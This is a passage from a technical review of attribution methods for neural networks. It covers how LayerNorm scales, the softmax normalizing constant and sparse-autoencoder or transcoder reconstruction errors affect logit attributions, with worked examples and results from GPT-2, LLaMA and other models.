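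The constant $\epsilon$ makes this slightly inexact. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, prove that when gradient times input passes back through LayerNorm's centering and division, the fraction of the total relevance that remains is

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x)}{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \epsilon} = \frac{\epsilon}{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \epsilon}.$$

With a variance of 1 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.000001, this is about one millionth. The individual contributions can still be large, so a map of them may look normal even though their total is meaningless. Ali and colleagues found that the total was almost anticorrelated with the output in a transformer that classified handwritten digits.

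In theory, the contributions from integrated gradients with a baseline of zero have the correct total. But the steep change near zero makes their sum hard to compute, and it also makes the individual contributions depend on $\epsilon$. In the example, adding an $\epsilon$ of 0.000001 to the squared length gives contributions of 3.75 for $a$ and −3.15 for $b$. With an $\epsilon$ of 0.00001, they are 3.31 and −2.71. The logit is 0.6 to six decimal places in both cases.

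In *LibraGrad*, Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024) measured the gap between the sum of the contributions and the output in seven image transformers. Integrated gradients with 50 steps had an average gap of 6.2, not much better than the 8.3 of gradient times input. *LibraGrad* also proves that this kind of numerical instability is unavoidable with a fixed number of steps.

### How much the scale matters for attention heads

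The difference between a component's frozen-scale contribution and its direct effect has a simple formula. Let $L$ be the logit without any constants added after the division, $d$ the component's frozen-scale contribution, and $s$ and $s'$ the scales before and after removing the component. The logit after removal is $(s/s')(L - d)$, so

$$\text{direct effect} = L - \frac{s}{s'}(L - d) = d + \Big(1 - \frac{s}{s'}\Big)(L - d).$$

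The last term is the relative change in scale times the rest of the logit. A small change in scale can therefore matter a lot if the component's contribution is small compared with the logit. If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 15 with the scale frozen, and removing it makes $s/s'$ equal to 1.02, its direct effect is 15 − 1.02 × 14.5 = 0.21, less than half of the frozen-scale contribution.

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) compared the two measures for every attention head in GPT-2 small, using 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens and the logit of the correct next token. The average absolute difference between the measures was 49% of the average absolute direct effect in the original model (95% confidence interval 30–66%), 58% after ordinary fine-tuning (39–75%), and 0% in a version without LayerNorm. The intervals overlap heavily,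 so there's little evidence that fine-tuning increased the difference.

The 49% means that a single head's contribution is often a poor estimate of how the logit would change if one removed the head's output at the end. The contributions in a frozen-scale attribution still add up to the logit.

The percentage can also depend on the zero point of the logits. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but if that number comes from the normalized stream, it changes $L$ and therefore the difference between the measures. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) shift the logits to average zero to avoid effects that are the same for all tokens.

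### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

To remove LayerNorm, Baroni and colleagues replaced the scale at each position with a fixed average. Doing this everywhere at once broke the models, so they replaced one normalization at a time and fine-tuned after each step, with a penalty to keep the scales similar across positions. When the scale is fixed, removing a component changes the logit by exactly its frozen-scale contribution, so the 0% follows from the design.

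The table shows the cross-entropy loss on a filtered version of The Pile, a large text collection. Lower is better.

| Model | Original | After ordinary fine-tuning | Without LayerNorm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| GPT-2 medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| GPT-2 large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

The models without LayerNorm were worse than the originals by 0.03 to 0.10. Further fine-tuning didn't close the gap between them and the models that had ordinary fine-tuning.

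The filter removed sequences with tokens that never appeared in the fine-tuning text. On the unfiltered collection, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had a loss of 130.2, compared with 2.4 for the original. Its median loss was slightly higher (1.09 instead of 1.01), so a few sequences with very large losses caused the increase.

The new models were also overconfident. In GPT-2 medium, the average entropy of the predictions, which measures their uncertainty, fell from 2.86 to 2.53. The calibration error, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints the first figure as 0.0019, but its confidence interval is 0.018 to 0.020.)

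Baroni and colleagues conclude that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". This conclusion seems too strong given the overconfidence and the rare, enormous losses. In a workshop version, Baroni, Khara and colleagues (2025) write only that LayerNorm is not essential for comparable performance.

The exact attributions describe a new model, as with the ResNet-50 that Grabska-Barwińska retrained without biases. The new model differs internally from the original in at least one clear way. In GPT-2 medium, the vector at the first token grows to a length of about 3,600 with LayerNorm but stays between about 300 and 500 without it.

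### Neurons that act through the scale

Component $b$ has counterparts in real models. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* examines "entropy neurons" in the last MLP, which have large output weights but barely affect any token's logit directly. They write to directions of the residual stream that the unembedding matrix, which turns the final vector into logits, maps nearly to zero. GPT-2 small has about a dozen such directions among the stream's 768 dimensions.

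An entropy neuron changes the length of the stream, which changes the scale and makes all the logits larger or smaller together. Suppose the example model chooses between two tokens with output directions (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Without $b$, the logits are 1 and −1, and softmax gives the first token a probability of 88%. With $b$, the logits are 0.6 and −0.6, and the probability is 77%, so the first token is still more likely but the model is less confident.

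In GPT-2, raising the scale should also move predictions toward common words. The final LayerNorm bias, which favors common words, isn't divided by the scale, so it makes up more of each logit when the rest shrinks.

The study measured the neurons' importance by replacing each neuron's activation with its average and recording the change in loss. It did this once with a recomputed scale and once with a frozen one. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, there was no significant difference between the two results. For six entropy neurons the difference was large, and in some cases only a small fraction of the effect remained when the scale was frozen. (The study calls the effect with a frozen scale the "direct effect", whereas Baroni and colleagues use this name when they recompute the scale.)

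Logit attribution therefore assigns these neurons almost no credit, although they are important to the model's output. The study found them in GPT-2 and also in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. One of their functions is to reduce the model's confidence when a text repeats itself, which limits the loss if the repetition stops.

Baroni and colleagues tested this mechanism by replacing the activations of the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 medium with their averages. This increased the loss in the original model but had no effect in the model without LayerNorm. The effect was also much smaller after ordinary fine-tuning, so fine-tuning explains part of the change. The result without LayerNorm is still expected, because a neuron that writes only to directions the unembedding maps to zero cannot affect the output once the scale is fixed.

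The loss of these neurons may explain some of the overconfidence. Baroni and colleagues suspect other causes too, since the increase was so large.

### Self-repair after ablation

The scale also makes ablations harder to interpret. When researchers ablate a head, the logit often falls by less than the head's frozen-scale contribution, an effect they call self-repair. Later components can cause it by changing their outputs to compensate. Rushing and Nanda found that the final normalization can also cause it, even when no later component compensates.

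A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream. When it does, removing it shortens the stream, and dividing by a smaller scale makes the remaining contributions larger. In the earlier example of a head that contributes 0.5 to a logit of 15, removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.21. The other 0.29 is self-repair caused entirely by the scale.

Rushing and Nanda measured the scale while ablating a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens to which the head contributed most. The scale fell on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output from unrelated text, on 99% when they replaced it with its average output, and on all of them when they replaced it with zero. For another head in that layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the logit even though the head's contribution was positive. Attention and the MLP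 run in parallel in this model, so only the final normalization follows the last attention layer, and no later component could have compensated.

They estimate that the scale accounts for possibly 30% of self-repair, but they measured the repair from the scale as a share of the head's original contribution, not of all self-repair. They also limited each value to between 0% and 100%, which turns negative values into zeros and can raise the average. They treat the figure as evidence that the effect exists rather than as a precise measurement. To reduce the problem, they suggest either freezing LayerNorm during the ablation or avoiding zero ablation.

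### Attribution methods that treat the divisor as a constant

Many gradient-based methods now freeze the scale, including a version of LRP by Ali and colleagues. They treat the denominator as a constant when differentiating, then compute gradient times input as usual. In the two-component example, this changes the contributions from 0.384 and −0.384 to 0.6 and 0. With the scale frozen, the division is linear, so it conserves relevance.

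Ali and colleagues also freeze the attention weights. They tested the two changes separately. Their test starts from an empty input and adds the most relevant parts first, and the score is higher if the probability of the correct class rises quickly.

| Method | Film reviews (SST-2) | Hate speech in tweets | Molecules (BACE) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient times input | 0.847 | 0.772 | 0.646 |
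| Attention weights frozen | 0.855 | 0.797 | 0.645 |
| Scale frozen | 0.907 | 0.829 | 0.702 |
| Both frozen | 0.908 | 0.838 | 0.707 |

Freezing the scale helped more than freezing the attention weights on all nine datasets in the study.

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi et al., 2024) uses the same rule for normalization and offers a theoretical justification. It approximates the division with its tangent line at zero and shows that each entry should then pass its relevance back unchanged. But this approximation is very poor. In the two-component example, with an $\epsilon$ of 0.000001 added to the squared length, the line has a slope of 1,000 and gives a logit of 3,000 instead of 0.6. The derivation works only because it drops this error or spreads it over the inputs. It shows that the rule is consistent with the framework, but not that the scale can't affect the output.

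The practical results are better evidence. On film reviews with LLaMA 2 7B, the faithfulness scores were 0.12 for gradient times input, 1.72 for Ali and colleagues' method, and 2.50 for AttnLRP. On Wikipedia text, they were 0.18, 7.85 and 10.93. Ali and colleagues' method and AttnLRP both freeze the scale, so AttnLRP's advantage must come from its rules for other operations.

LibraGrad freezes the scale and the attention weights, and corrects the gradients of activation functions and of units that multiply two numbers. In the seven image transformers, this reduced the average gap between the full gradient's contributions and the output from 11.0 to 0.0. To see which corrections mattered, Mehri and colleagues left them out one at a time. They scored each version by hiding the most important parts of each image first, and a higher score means the classifier failed sooner.

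| Version of LibraGrad | Score on EVA2-S |
| --- | --- |
| All corrections | 74.1 |
| Without the correction for normalization | 55.3 |
| Without the correction for attention | 68.0 |
| Without the correction for multiplied numbers | 69.8 |
| Without the correction for activation functions | 74.0 |
| All corrections, but without bias terms | 73.9 |
| No corrections | 50.9 |

The correction for normalization was clearly the most important. The better scores more likely come from freezing the scale, which removes the misleading negative credit that ordinary gradients assign through the denominator, than from having the correct sum. Dropping the bias terms removed part of the sum but barely changed the score. The maps in this test also add up attributions from every layer, so they wouldn't sum to the output anyway.

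The corrections also interact. Leaving out both the normalization and attention corrections gave 63.6, a better result than leaving out the normalization correction alone.

### Does a constant divisor help to predict interventions?

In activation patching, researchers copy an activation from one prompt into the model's run on another and measure how the output changes. Attribution patching estimates this change from a gradient, which is much faster but often inaccurate. Many researchers blamed LayerNorm for the errors, so removing it should have made the estimates more accurate.

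Baroni and colleagues tested attribution patching on GPT-2 small with and without LayerNorm, using 480 prompts that required completing a sentence with the right person's name. They patched the residual stream before each layer, where attribution patching is known to do badly. The errors were about the same in both versions, so they conclude that other nonlinear parts of the transformer probably cause them.

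*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the ordinary gradient in attribution patching with one that follows LRP rules, including a frozen normalization scale. On the same kind of task, the paper reports that the correlation with activation patching rose from 0.006 to 0.956 for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 large.

These results are compatible, because RelP also freezes the attention weights and part of each activation function. RelP also improved the estimates for GPT-2 small's residual stream, where removing LayerNorm alone had made no difference. This suggests that most of RelP's gain there comes from its other rules, or from combining them with a frozen scale.

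### Giving the scale its own share

One can also keep the correct total without ignoring changes in the scale. *MambaLIFT* (2026), a method for image models, compares the input with a reference, as DeepLIFT does. Let $\xi$ be an entry of the stream after subtracting the average, and let $r$ be 1 divided by the scale. LayerNorm multiplies the two, and the change in their product splits exactly into

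$$\Delta(r\xi) = \bar r\,\Delta\xi + \bar\xi\,\Delta r,$$

where the bars denote the midpoint between the reference value and the actual value. The first term is the effect of changing the entry, and the second is the effect of changing the scale. The method then passes the second term back to the entries that changed the scale.

In the two-component example, suppose the reference is the stream with $a$ alone. Adding $b$ leaves the first entry at 3 but changes $r$ from 1/3 to 1/5, so the second term is 3 × (1/5 − 1/3) = −0.4. Only $b$ changed the scale, so the full −0.4 is attributed to $b$, and the logit falls from 1 to 0.6. The result depends on the reference, as with any other baseline method. *MambaLIFT* describes this kind of completeness as an accounting property, which doesn't make an attribution unique or causally valid.

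### When freezing the scale is reasonable

Freezing the scale is defensible because it measures something different from the direct effect. A frozen-scale contribution is the amount a component added in the token's direction, given the scale the model used. A direct effect is how much the logit would have changed if the component had been missing at the end. Frozen-scale contributions add up to the logit, so each can be read as a component's share of it. Direct effects generally don't add up to the logit, and in the example they total 0.2.

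The scale matters little when explaining why one token got a higher logit than another. A component that acts only through the scale can't change the order of the logits, unless the model adds a bias after the division, as GPT-2 does.

Comparing heads at the same position is also fairly safe, because they share a divisor. Some researchers leave the scale out. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), for instance, describes logit attribution while "ignoring layer normalization". According to *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026), this inflates the contributions but keeps the ranking of heads within one prediction step. That is true of leaving out the divisor, but leaving out $\gamma$ can change the ranking, because $\gamma$ multiplies each entry of the stream by a different number. Without the scale, one also can't compare the sizes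 of contributions across prompts.

A frozen-scale attribution has to include every normalization between a component and the logit. Most current language models normalize the input of each layer, but OLMo-2 and OLMo-3 normalize its output before adding it to the stream. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found that leaving out this output normalization made the heads' contributions add up to 3.05 times the correct amount, while including it with a frozen scale gave 0.9999 times. The original BERT normalizes after each addition to the stream, and Chen and colleagues note that their method would need a different decomposition for such models.

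Small models can be trained without normalization, which avoids the problem. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) does this to study how attention and feed-forward layers divide the computation in simple arithmetic. Training the same models with RMSNorm produced similar patterns but smaller differences between architectures. Baroni and colleagues expect training without normalization to work only for small language models.

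Freezing the scale is a poor choice for questions about confidence. In the two-token example, it gives $b$ zero contribution to both logits, although $b$ lowers the winner's probability from 88% to 77%. To see how much of a component's effect comes from the scale, one can measure the effect with the scale frozen and again with it recomputed, as the study of entropy neurons did.

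## The normalizing constant of the softmax

A model's confidence depends on all its logits together, so even a complete attribution of one logit doesn't explain a probability. Softmax gives token $t$ the probability $e^{z_t}/Z$, where $z_t$ is the token's logit and $Z = \sum_i e^{z_i}$ adds up the exponentials of all the logits. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log p_t = z_t - \log Z.$$

Suppose tokens A, B and C have logits of 3, 1 and 0. Then $Z$ is 20.09 + 2.72 + 1 = 23.80, and $\log Z$ is 3.17. The log-probabilities are −0.17, −2.17 and −3.17, or 84%, 11% and 4% as probabilities. The contributions to A's logit add up to 3, so if they are used to explain A's log-probability, the leftover is −3.17.

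Every component affects $\log Z$, because it can change the logit of every token. The derivative of $\log Z$ with respect to a logit is that token's probability. If token B has probability 0.1, a component that adds 0.1 only to B's logit raises $\log Z$ by about 0.01, which lowers token A's log-probability by the same amount.

Adding 10 to every logit raises $\log Z$ from 3.17 to 13.17 but leaves all the probabilities unchanged, a property called shift invariance. If one component added this 10, however, an attribution of A's logit would credit that component with 10 units and the rest of the model with a total of 3.

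### Changing the explanation but not the prediction

The shift can also depend on the input. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, consider adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit. This leaves every prediction unchanged but adds the gradient of $g$ to the gradient of each logit. Since $g$ is arbitrary, one can give logit gradients almost any structure this way. Srinivas and Fleuret list their own FullGrad among the methods that rely on individual logits.

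Lerma and Lucas (2023) made such a change to the image classifier VGG19 in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*. They added up the activations in the top left corner of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. They then used Grad-CAM, which makes a heatmap by weighting a layer's activation maps by their average gradients. The heatmaps for the logits moved to the top left corner, whether the picture showed a soccer ball, a maze or a dog, but those for the probabilities didn't change. Further training wouldn't remove the added term, because the training loss doesn't depend on it.

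Large shifts common to all logits also occur without tampering. Chen and colleagues found that the target token's raw logit in GPT-2 is around −100. LRP contributions must sum to roughly this number, and their sum was negative on 99.5% of the examples. The resulting maps were inverted, and AttnLRP's rankings counted as faithful in only 6% of cases, compared with about 50% for a random ranking.

Logit gradients usually look sensible, which is puzzling if they can be arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that ordinary training may make a class's logit measure how typical an image is of that class, even though classification doesn't require this. The logit's gradient would then show which changes would make the image more typical.

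To test this, they trained four versions of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. A penalty called score matching makes the logits a better model of the images in each class, and anti-score-matching makes them a worse one. Another penalty only keeps the gradients small. As a check, they generated images by following each network's logit gradients and measured how often a separate classifier recognized the intended class.

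| Training | Accuracy | Generated images recognized |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Small gradients | 76.60% | 80.07% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |

They then replaced the pixels that had the smallest gradients and measured accuracy. The gradients of the last two networks were best at finding unimportant pixels, and those of the anti-score-matched network were worst. The last two networks' gradients even explained the ordinary network better than its own gradients did.

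Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that logit gradients reflect what is typical of a class, which may differ from what separates it from other classes. They advise against using these gradients for interpretability. The argument from shift invariance is exact, but the experiment is weaker evidence. The four networks make different predictions, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a shift common to all logits. The penalties may also help by making the gradients less noisy.

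Using the loss or the probability removes the common shift but doesn't make gradients reliable in general. Srinivas and Fleuret also consider adding a tiny, rapidly oscillating function to the loss. For example, a sine wave with amplitude 0.001 and angular frequency 100,000 changes the loss by at most 0.001 but its slope by up to 100.

### Three ways to remove the shift

The three common remedies are to subtract the mean logit, to take the difference between two tokens' logits, or to attribute the log-probability itself. Suppose three components, P, Q and R, add these amounts to the logits:

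| Component | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Q | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| R | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Logit | 13 | 11 | 10 |

The probabilities are the same as before. The credit for A depends on what one attributes:

| Quantity | P | Q | R | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw logit of A | 2 | 1 | 10 | 13 |
| Logit of A minus the mean logit | 1.67 | 0 | 0 | 1.67 |
| Logit of A minus logit of B | 3 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
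| Logit of A minus logit of C | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Log-probability of A, by gradient | 0.427 | −0.072 | 0 | 0.354 |
| Log-probability of A, by ablation | 1.24 | 0 | 0 | 1.24 |

All three remedies give R zero credit, but they give different results for Q. Q counts against A when A is compared with B, and for A when A is compared with C. Removing Q leaves A's probability at exactly 84%, because the removal only swaps the probabilities of B and C.

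### Subtracting the mean logit

Attributing the centered logit, $z_t - \bar z$, explains why the model favors a token over the average token. One subtracts the average output direction of all tokens from the target's direction and then proceeds as in ordinary logit attribution. The contributions sum to the centered logit. Chen and colleagues used this in place of the raw logit for GPT-2. Rushing and Nanda, who study self-repair, note that the centered logit can't detect a later component that responds to an ablation by raising every logit equally.

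Chen and colleagues' claim that centering measures how much a component raises the target's probability is only partly true, because the mean gives every token the same weight, however unlikely it is. Suppose a model with 50,000 tokens gives A a probability of 50% and B 40%, and a component adds 1 to A's logit, 2 to B's and nothing to the others. The mean logit barely changes, so the component's centered credit for A is almost +1, even though removing the component would raise A's probability from 50% to 54%.

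Centering also makes little difference when the logits have no large common part. In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) used nine classifiers and slightly changed the pixels of ImageNet photographs in the direction indicated by an attribution. The changes raised the class's logit both when the attribution was of the raw logit and when it was of the logit's difference from the other classes' mean. When the attribution was based on a comparison with the strongest other class, or with all other classes weighted by probability, the changes raised the probability and the accuracy instead.

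### Choosing a comparison token

Attributing the difference between two tokens' logits helps explain why the model prefers one token to the other. This difference equals the difference between their log-probabilities because $\log Z$ cancels, and logit attribution splits it exactly if one includes any bias that differs between the tokens.

Philosophers and social scientists call the second alternative the foil. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) gives the example of someone who drank water because he was thirsty. Thirst explains why he drank water rather than nothing, but not why he chose water over tea. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) applies this idea to next-word prediction by computing gradients and by erasing input tokens.

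The foil has to suit the question. If a model completes a sentence with the correct name, comparing it with the other name in the sentence isolates how the model chose between them. A component that raises both names equally, far above all other words, gets zero credit, although it may be why the model answers with a name. The foil can also be a group. For sentences about a war that "lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", Chen and colleagues compared the average output direction of all valid two-digit endings with that of all invalid ones.

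Choosing a foil is harder for ordinary text. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study why language models make mistakes on standard benchmarks. They attribute the difference between the logit of the first wrong token and that of a correct alternative. Four language models proposed the location of the first error, and people checked it. Substituting the alternative had to put the model back on a correct path, and the wrong token's logit had to exceed the alternative's by more than 1.

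These conditions held for only 40.7% of failures on mathematics problems, 20.8% on instruction following, 19.6% on coding and 17.0% on long agent tasks. Tan and colleagues found the attributions informative for only some of the failures that met the conditions. Their results therefore apply to mistakes that depend on one identifiable token, which may not be typical of other mistakes.

The foil should also stay fixed during an experiment. If the foil is always A's strongest rival, an ablation can change which token that is, and the measured effect then mixes two comparisons. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) therefore fixes the reference answer and its strongest rival before intervening. This works even when the model's answer is wrong, since the logit difference can start out negative.

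### Attributing the log-probability

The log-probability doesn't require a foil. If a component adds $c_i$ to the logit of each token $i$, its gradient-based credit for token $t$ is

$$c_t - \sum_i p_i c_i = (1 - p_t)\sum_{s \neq t} \alpha_s (c_t - c_s), \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{p_s}{1 - p_t}.$$

The right-hand side is the average of the comparisons with every other token, weighted by how likely each token is, times the total probability of those tokens. For Q, the comparison with B is −1, with a weight of 0.73, and the comparison with C is +1, with a weight of 0.27. The average is −0.46, and multiplying it by 0.156 gives −0.072.

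These credits sum to $z_t - \sum_i p_i z_i$, which exceeds the log-probability by the entropy of the prediction. In the example, the sum is 0.354, the log-probability is −0.170, and the entropy is 0.524. Using gradients therefore replaces the leftover $\log Z$ with the entropy, which is zero only when the model is certain.

Ablation measures the actual change in the log-probability, but the effects of ablating each component separately don't generally sum to the effect of ablating them all either. Removing all three components leaves three equal logits and a log-probability of −1.10. The components together therefore raise the log-probability by 0.93, but their individual effects sum to 1.24. Shapley values or integrated gradients, with −1.10 as the baseline output, would divide exactly 0.93 among the components.

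High confidence also shrinks the credits. At a probability of 99.9%, the factor $1 - p_t$ makes every credit a thousand times smaller than the average comparison. According to Grabska-Barwińska, this is why researchers originally switched from probabilities to logits. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) shows a photograph of an axolotl that ResNet-18 classified with a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$. Grad-CAM found the animal when applied to the logit but not the probability. But on a picture of a cat and a dog, the logit heatmap for the cat wrongly highlighted the dog, and the probability heatmap didn't.

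Cai attributes the sum of the logit and the log-probability. This keeps the heatmap from vanishing but brings back the raw logit, so R would again get 10 units of credit. Wang and Wang, in *Why Not Other Classes?* (2022), propose a weighted contrast that avoids both problems if computed from the logits. It is the formula above without the factor $1 - p_t$.

### Logits or probabilities in practice

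Eriksson and colleagues also tested the weighted contrast on photographs of birds for which the classifier rated at least two species plausible. With Grad-CAM, the ordinary heatmaps for the top two species looked much alike, while the contrastive ones were almost complementary. Blurring everything except the regions that favored the second species raised that species' share of the pair's combined probability from 0.288 to 0.461 with the ordinary heatmaps and to 0.759 with the contrastive ones. This measure favors contrastive methods because it compares two classes, but it is still a fair test for explaining why the classifier predicted one species rather than another.

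Papers give conflicting advice on whether to use logits or probabilities. In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023), Lerma and Lucas generally favor probabilities, except for methods such as Grad-CAM, whose gradients can vanish. They recommend probabilities for integrated gradients, which also uses points on the path where the model is less certain. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found the opposite, that methods like Grad-CAM did better with probabilities and methods like integrated gradients did better with logits. Neither result settles which score to use, because the two scores measure different things.

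Lerma and Lucas also tried log-probabilities and saw little difference from probabilities in most cases. When a method uses the gradient at a single point, the two heatmaps must match after rescaling, because the gradients differ only by the factor $p_t$. Methods that follow a path can produce different heatmaps because $p_t$ changes along the path.

Probabilities have a further advantage for answers longer than one token. Each position has its own $\log Z$, so a sum of raw logits would include a separate arbitrary shift at every position. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) therefore measures how much the probability of a whole response depends on knowing a particular prompt token. *DeltaTrace* (2026) keeps the response fixed, masks some of the prompt, and divides the change in the response's probability score among only the masked tokens.

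## Reconstruction error when learned features are the components

One attention head or MLP often does many unrelated things, so its contribution to a logit can be hard to interpret. Researchers therefore train a second network that approximates an activation as a sum of more specific features, such as one for the names of sports. The difference between the activation and this sum is the reconstruction error.

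The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, describe its general form. For an activation $x$, it computes

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad x = \sum_i z_i d_i + b_{\text{dec}} + e.$$

Here $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, $d_i$ is its direction, $b_{\text{dec}}$ is a learned constant called the decoder bias, and $e$ is the error. The function $\sigma$ sets most strengths to zero. The encoder bias $b_{\text{enc}}$ affects which features are active but adds no term to the sum.

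If $x$ is the final residual stream, projecting every term onto a token's output direction $u$ and dividing by the frozen scale gives the contribution of each feature, the decoder bias, and the error to the logit. Suppose the activation is (5, 2) and the scale is 1. Feature 1 adds (3, 0), feature 2 adds (0, 1), the decoder bias adds (1, 0.5), and the error is the remaining (1, 0.5).

| Output direction | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Decoder bias | Error | Logit |
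| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, −1) | 3 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| (1, −2) | 3 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The error's squared length is about 4% of the activation's in both rows, but the error contributes 17% of the first logit and none of the second. Its relative size alone therefore doesn't determine how much it contributes to a token's logit.

### Adding the error back

A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input. An SAE feature is typically a combination of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so it is hard to trace how one feature affects another through an MLP. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda use transcoders for this reason in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*.

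*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses cross-layer transcoders, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. When these reconstructions replaced every MLP in an 18-layer language model, the new model's most likely next token matched the original's on only 50% of test prompts. Reconstruction errors in early layers can compound in later ones.

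To study a single prompt, researchers add each reconstruction error back as a constant, so that all the activations and logits match the original model's exactly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that this match holds only on that prompt, because the errors are specific to it.

The match is not evidence that the features are good, because the error is defined as whatever they miss. A transcoder with random features would also match perfectly, but with larger errors. The error also cancels mistakes in the features' contributions. If a feature wrongly adds 2 to a logit, the error adds −2, so the sum is right even though the feature's contribution is wrong.

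The corrected model can also respond differently from the original when perturbed. Ameisen and colleagues applied perturbations to both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. One likely reason is that the errors stay constant in the corrected model, while in the original the part of the computation that the features miss can respond to the perturbation. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that holding the normalization scales constant explains much of the discrepancy in the size of the effects.

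### How an attribution graph works

An attribution graph shows how the tokens of a prompt led to an output, with features as the intermediate steps. Ameisen and colleagues build one as follows:

1. Run the model on the prompt and hold its attention weights and normalization scales fixed at their actual values.
2. Compute the active features and the reconstruction error at every layer and token position.
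3. Create a node for each token embedding, each active feature at each position, each error (one per layer and position), and each output logit of interest.
4. Draw an edge from each source $s$ to each later feature or logit $t$ that it affects, with the value $A_{s \to t} = a_s w_{s \to t}$. Here $a_s$ is the source's strength and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the direct paths between the two, through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads.
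5. Remove the nodes and edges with little influence on the output.

A feature's incoming edges add up to its value just before its activation function. Once the attention weights and normalization scales are fixed, everything between two features is linear, so there is no interaction to divide. Earlier feature circuits by Marks and colleagues used SAEs and estimated the effects with gradients. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) chose transcoders for their *circuit-tracer* software because the edges are more accurate.

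Token and error nodes have no incoming edges. This is natural for tokens, which come from the prompt. But errors result from earlier computation that the graph can't show, so error nodes "pop out of nowhere", as Ameisen and colleagues write.

The graph has no nodes for biases. The biases inside an MLP affect the output that the transcoder reconstructs, so the features and errors include their effect. Each feature also has a learned threshold that, like an encoder bias, determines whether the feature is active. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) follows Ameisen and colleagues in using no encoder or decoder biases, but Hanna and colleagues' general formula for transcoders includes both. A decoder bias, or a bias in the model's attention layers, would need its own node or a place in an existing one for the edges to add up exactly.

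### The completeness and replacement scores

Since the sums are exact for any transcoder, Ameisen and colleagues use two other scores to measure how much of a graph the features explain. They first take the absolute value of every edge and rescale each node's incoming edges to sum to 1.

- The completeness score is the share of a node's incoming edges that doesn't come from error nodes, averaged over all nodes, with more weight for nodes that influence the output more.
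- The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that starts at the token embeddings and never passes through an error node.

Suppose a logit gets +6 from a feature and −2 from an error node, and the feature gets +3 from a token and +1 from another error node. In absolute value, non-error nodes supply 6/8 of the logit's input and 3/4 of the feature's. Both fractions are 0.75, so the completeness score is 0.75. The replacement score is 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.56, because only paths that avoid error nodes at both steps count.

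Neither score measures completeness, meaning whether the contributions sum to a stated total. Here the contributions sum to the logit's exact value, 6 − 2 = 4. If the error contributed +2 instead of −2, the logit would be 8 and both scores would stay the same.

Ameisen and colleagues give scores for a prompt that the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". Cross-layer transcoders scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37. Path length probably explains much of the difference in replacement scores, because each extra step can introduce another error. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with separate ones.

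Pruning adds to the leftover. For one acronym prompt, a graph of 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, with the removed nodes counted as errors. The default pruning settings reduced the graph to 55 nodes and the score to 0.70.

Zhuo and colleagues calculated both scores on 100 prompts for Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers. They trained cross-layer transcoders with 32,768 features per layer and several rules for choosing the active ones.

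| Active features | Average number per token | Unexplained variance | Completeness score | Replacement score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All above a learned threshold | 452 | 32.2% | 0.897 | 0.589 |
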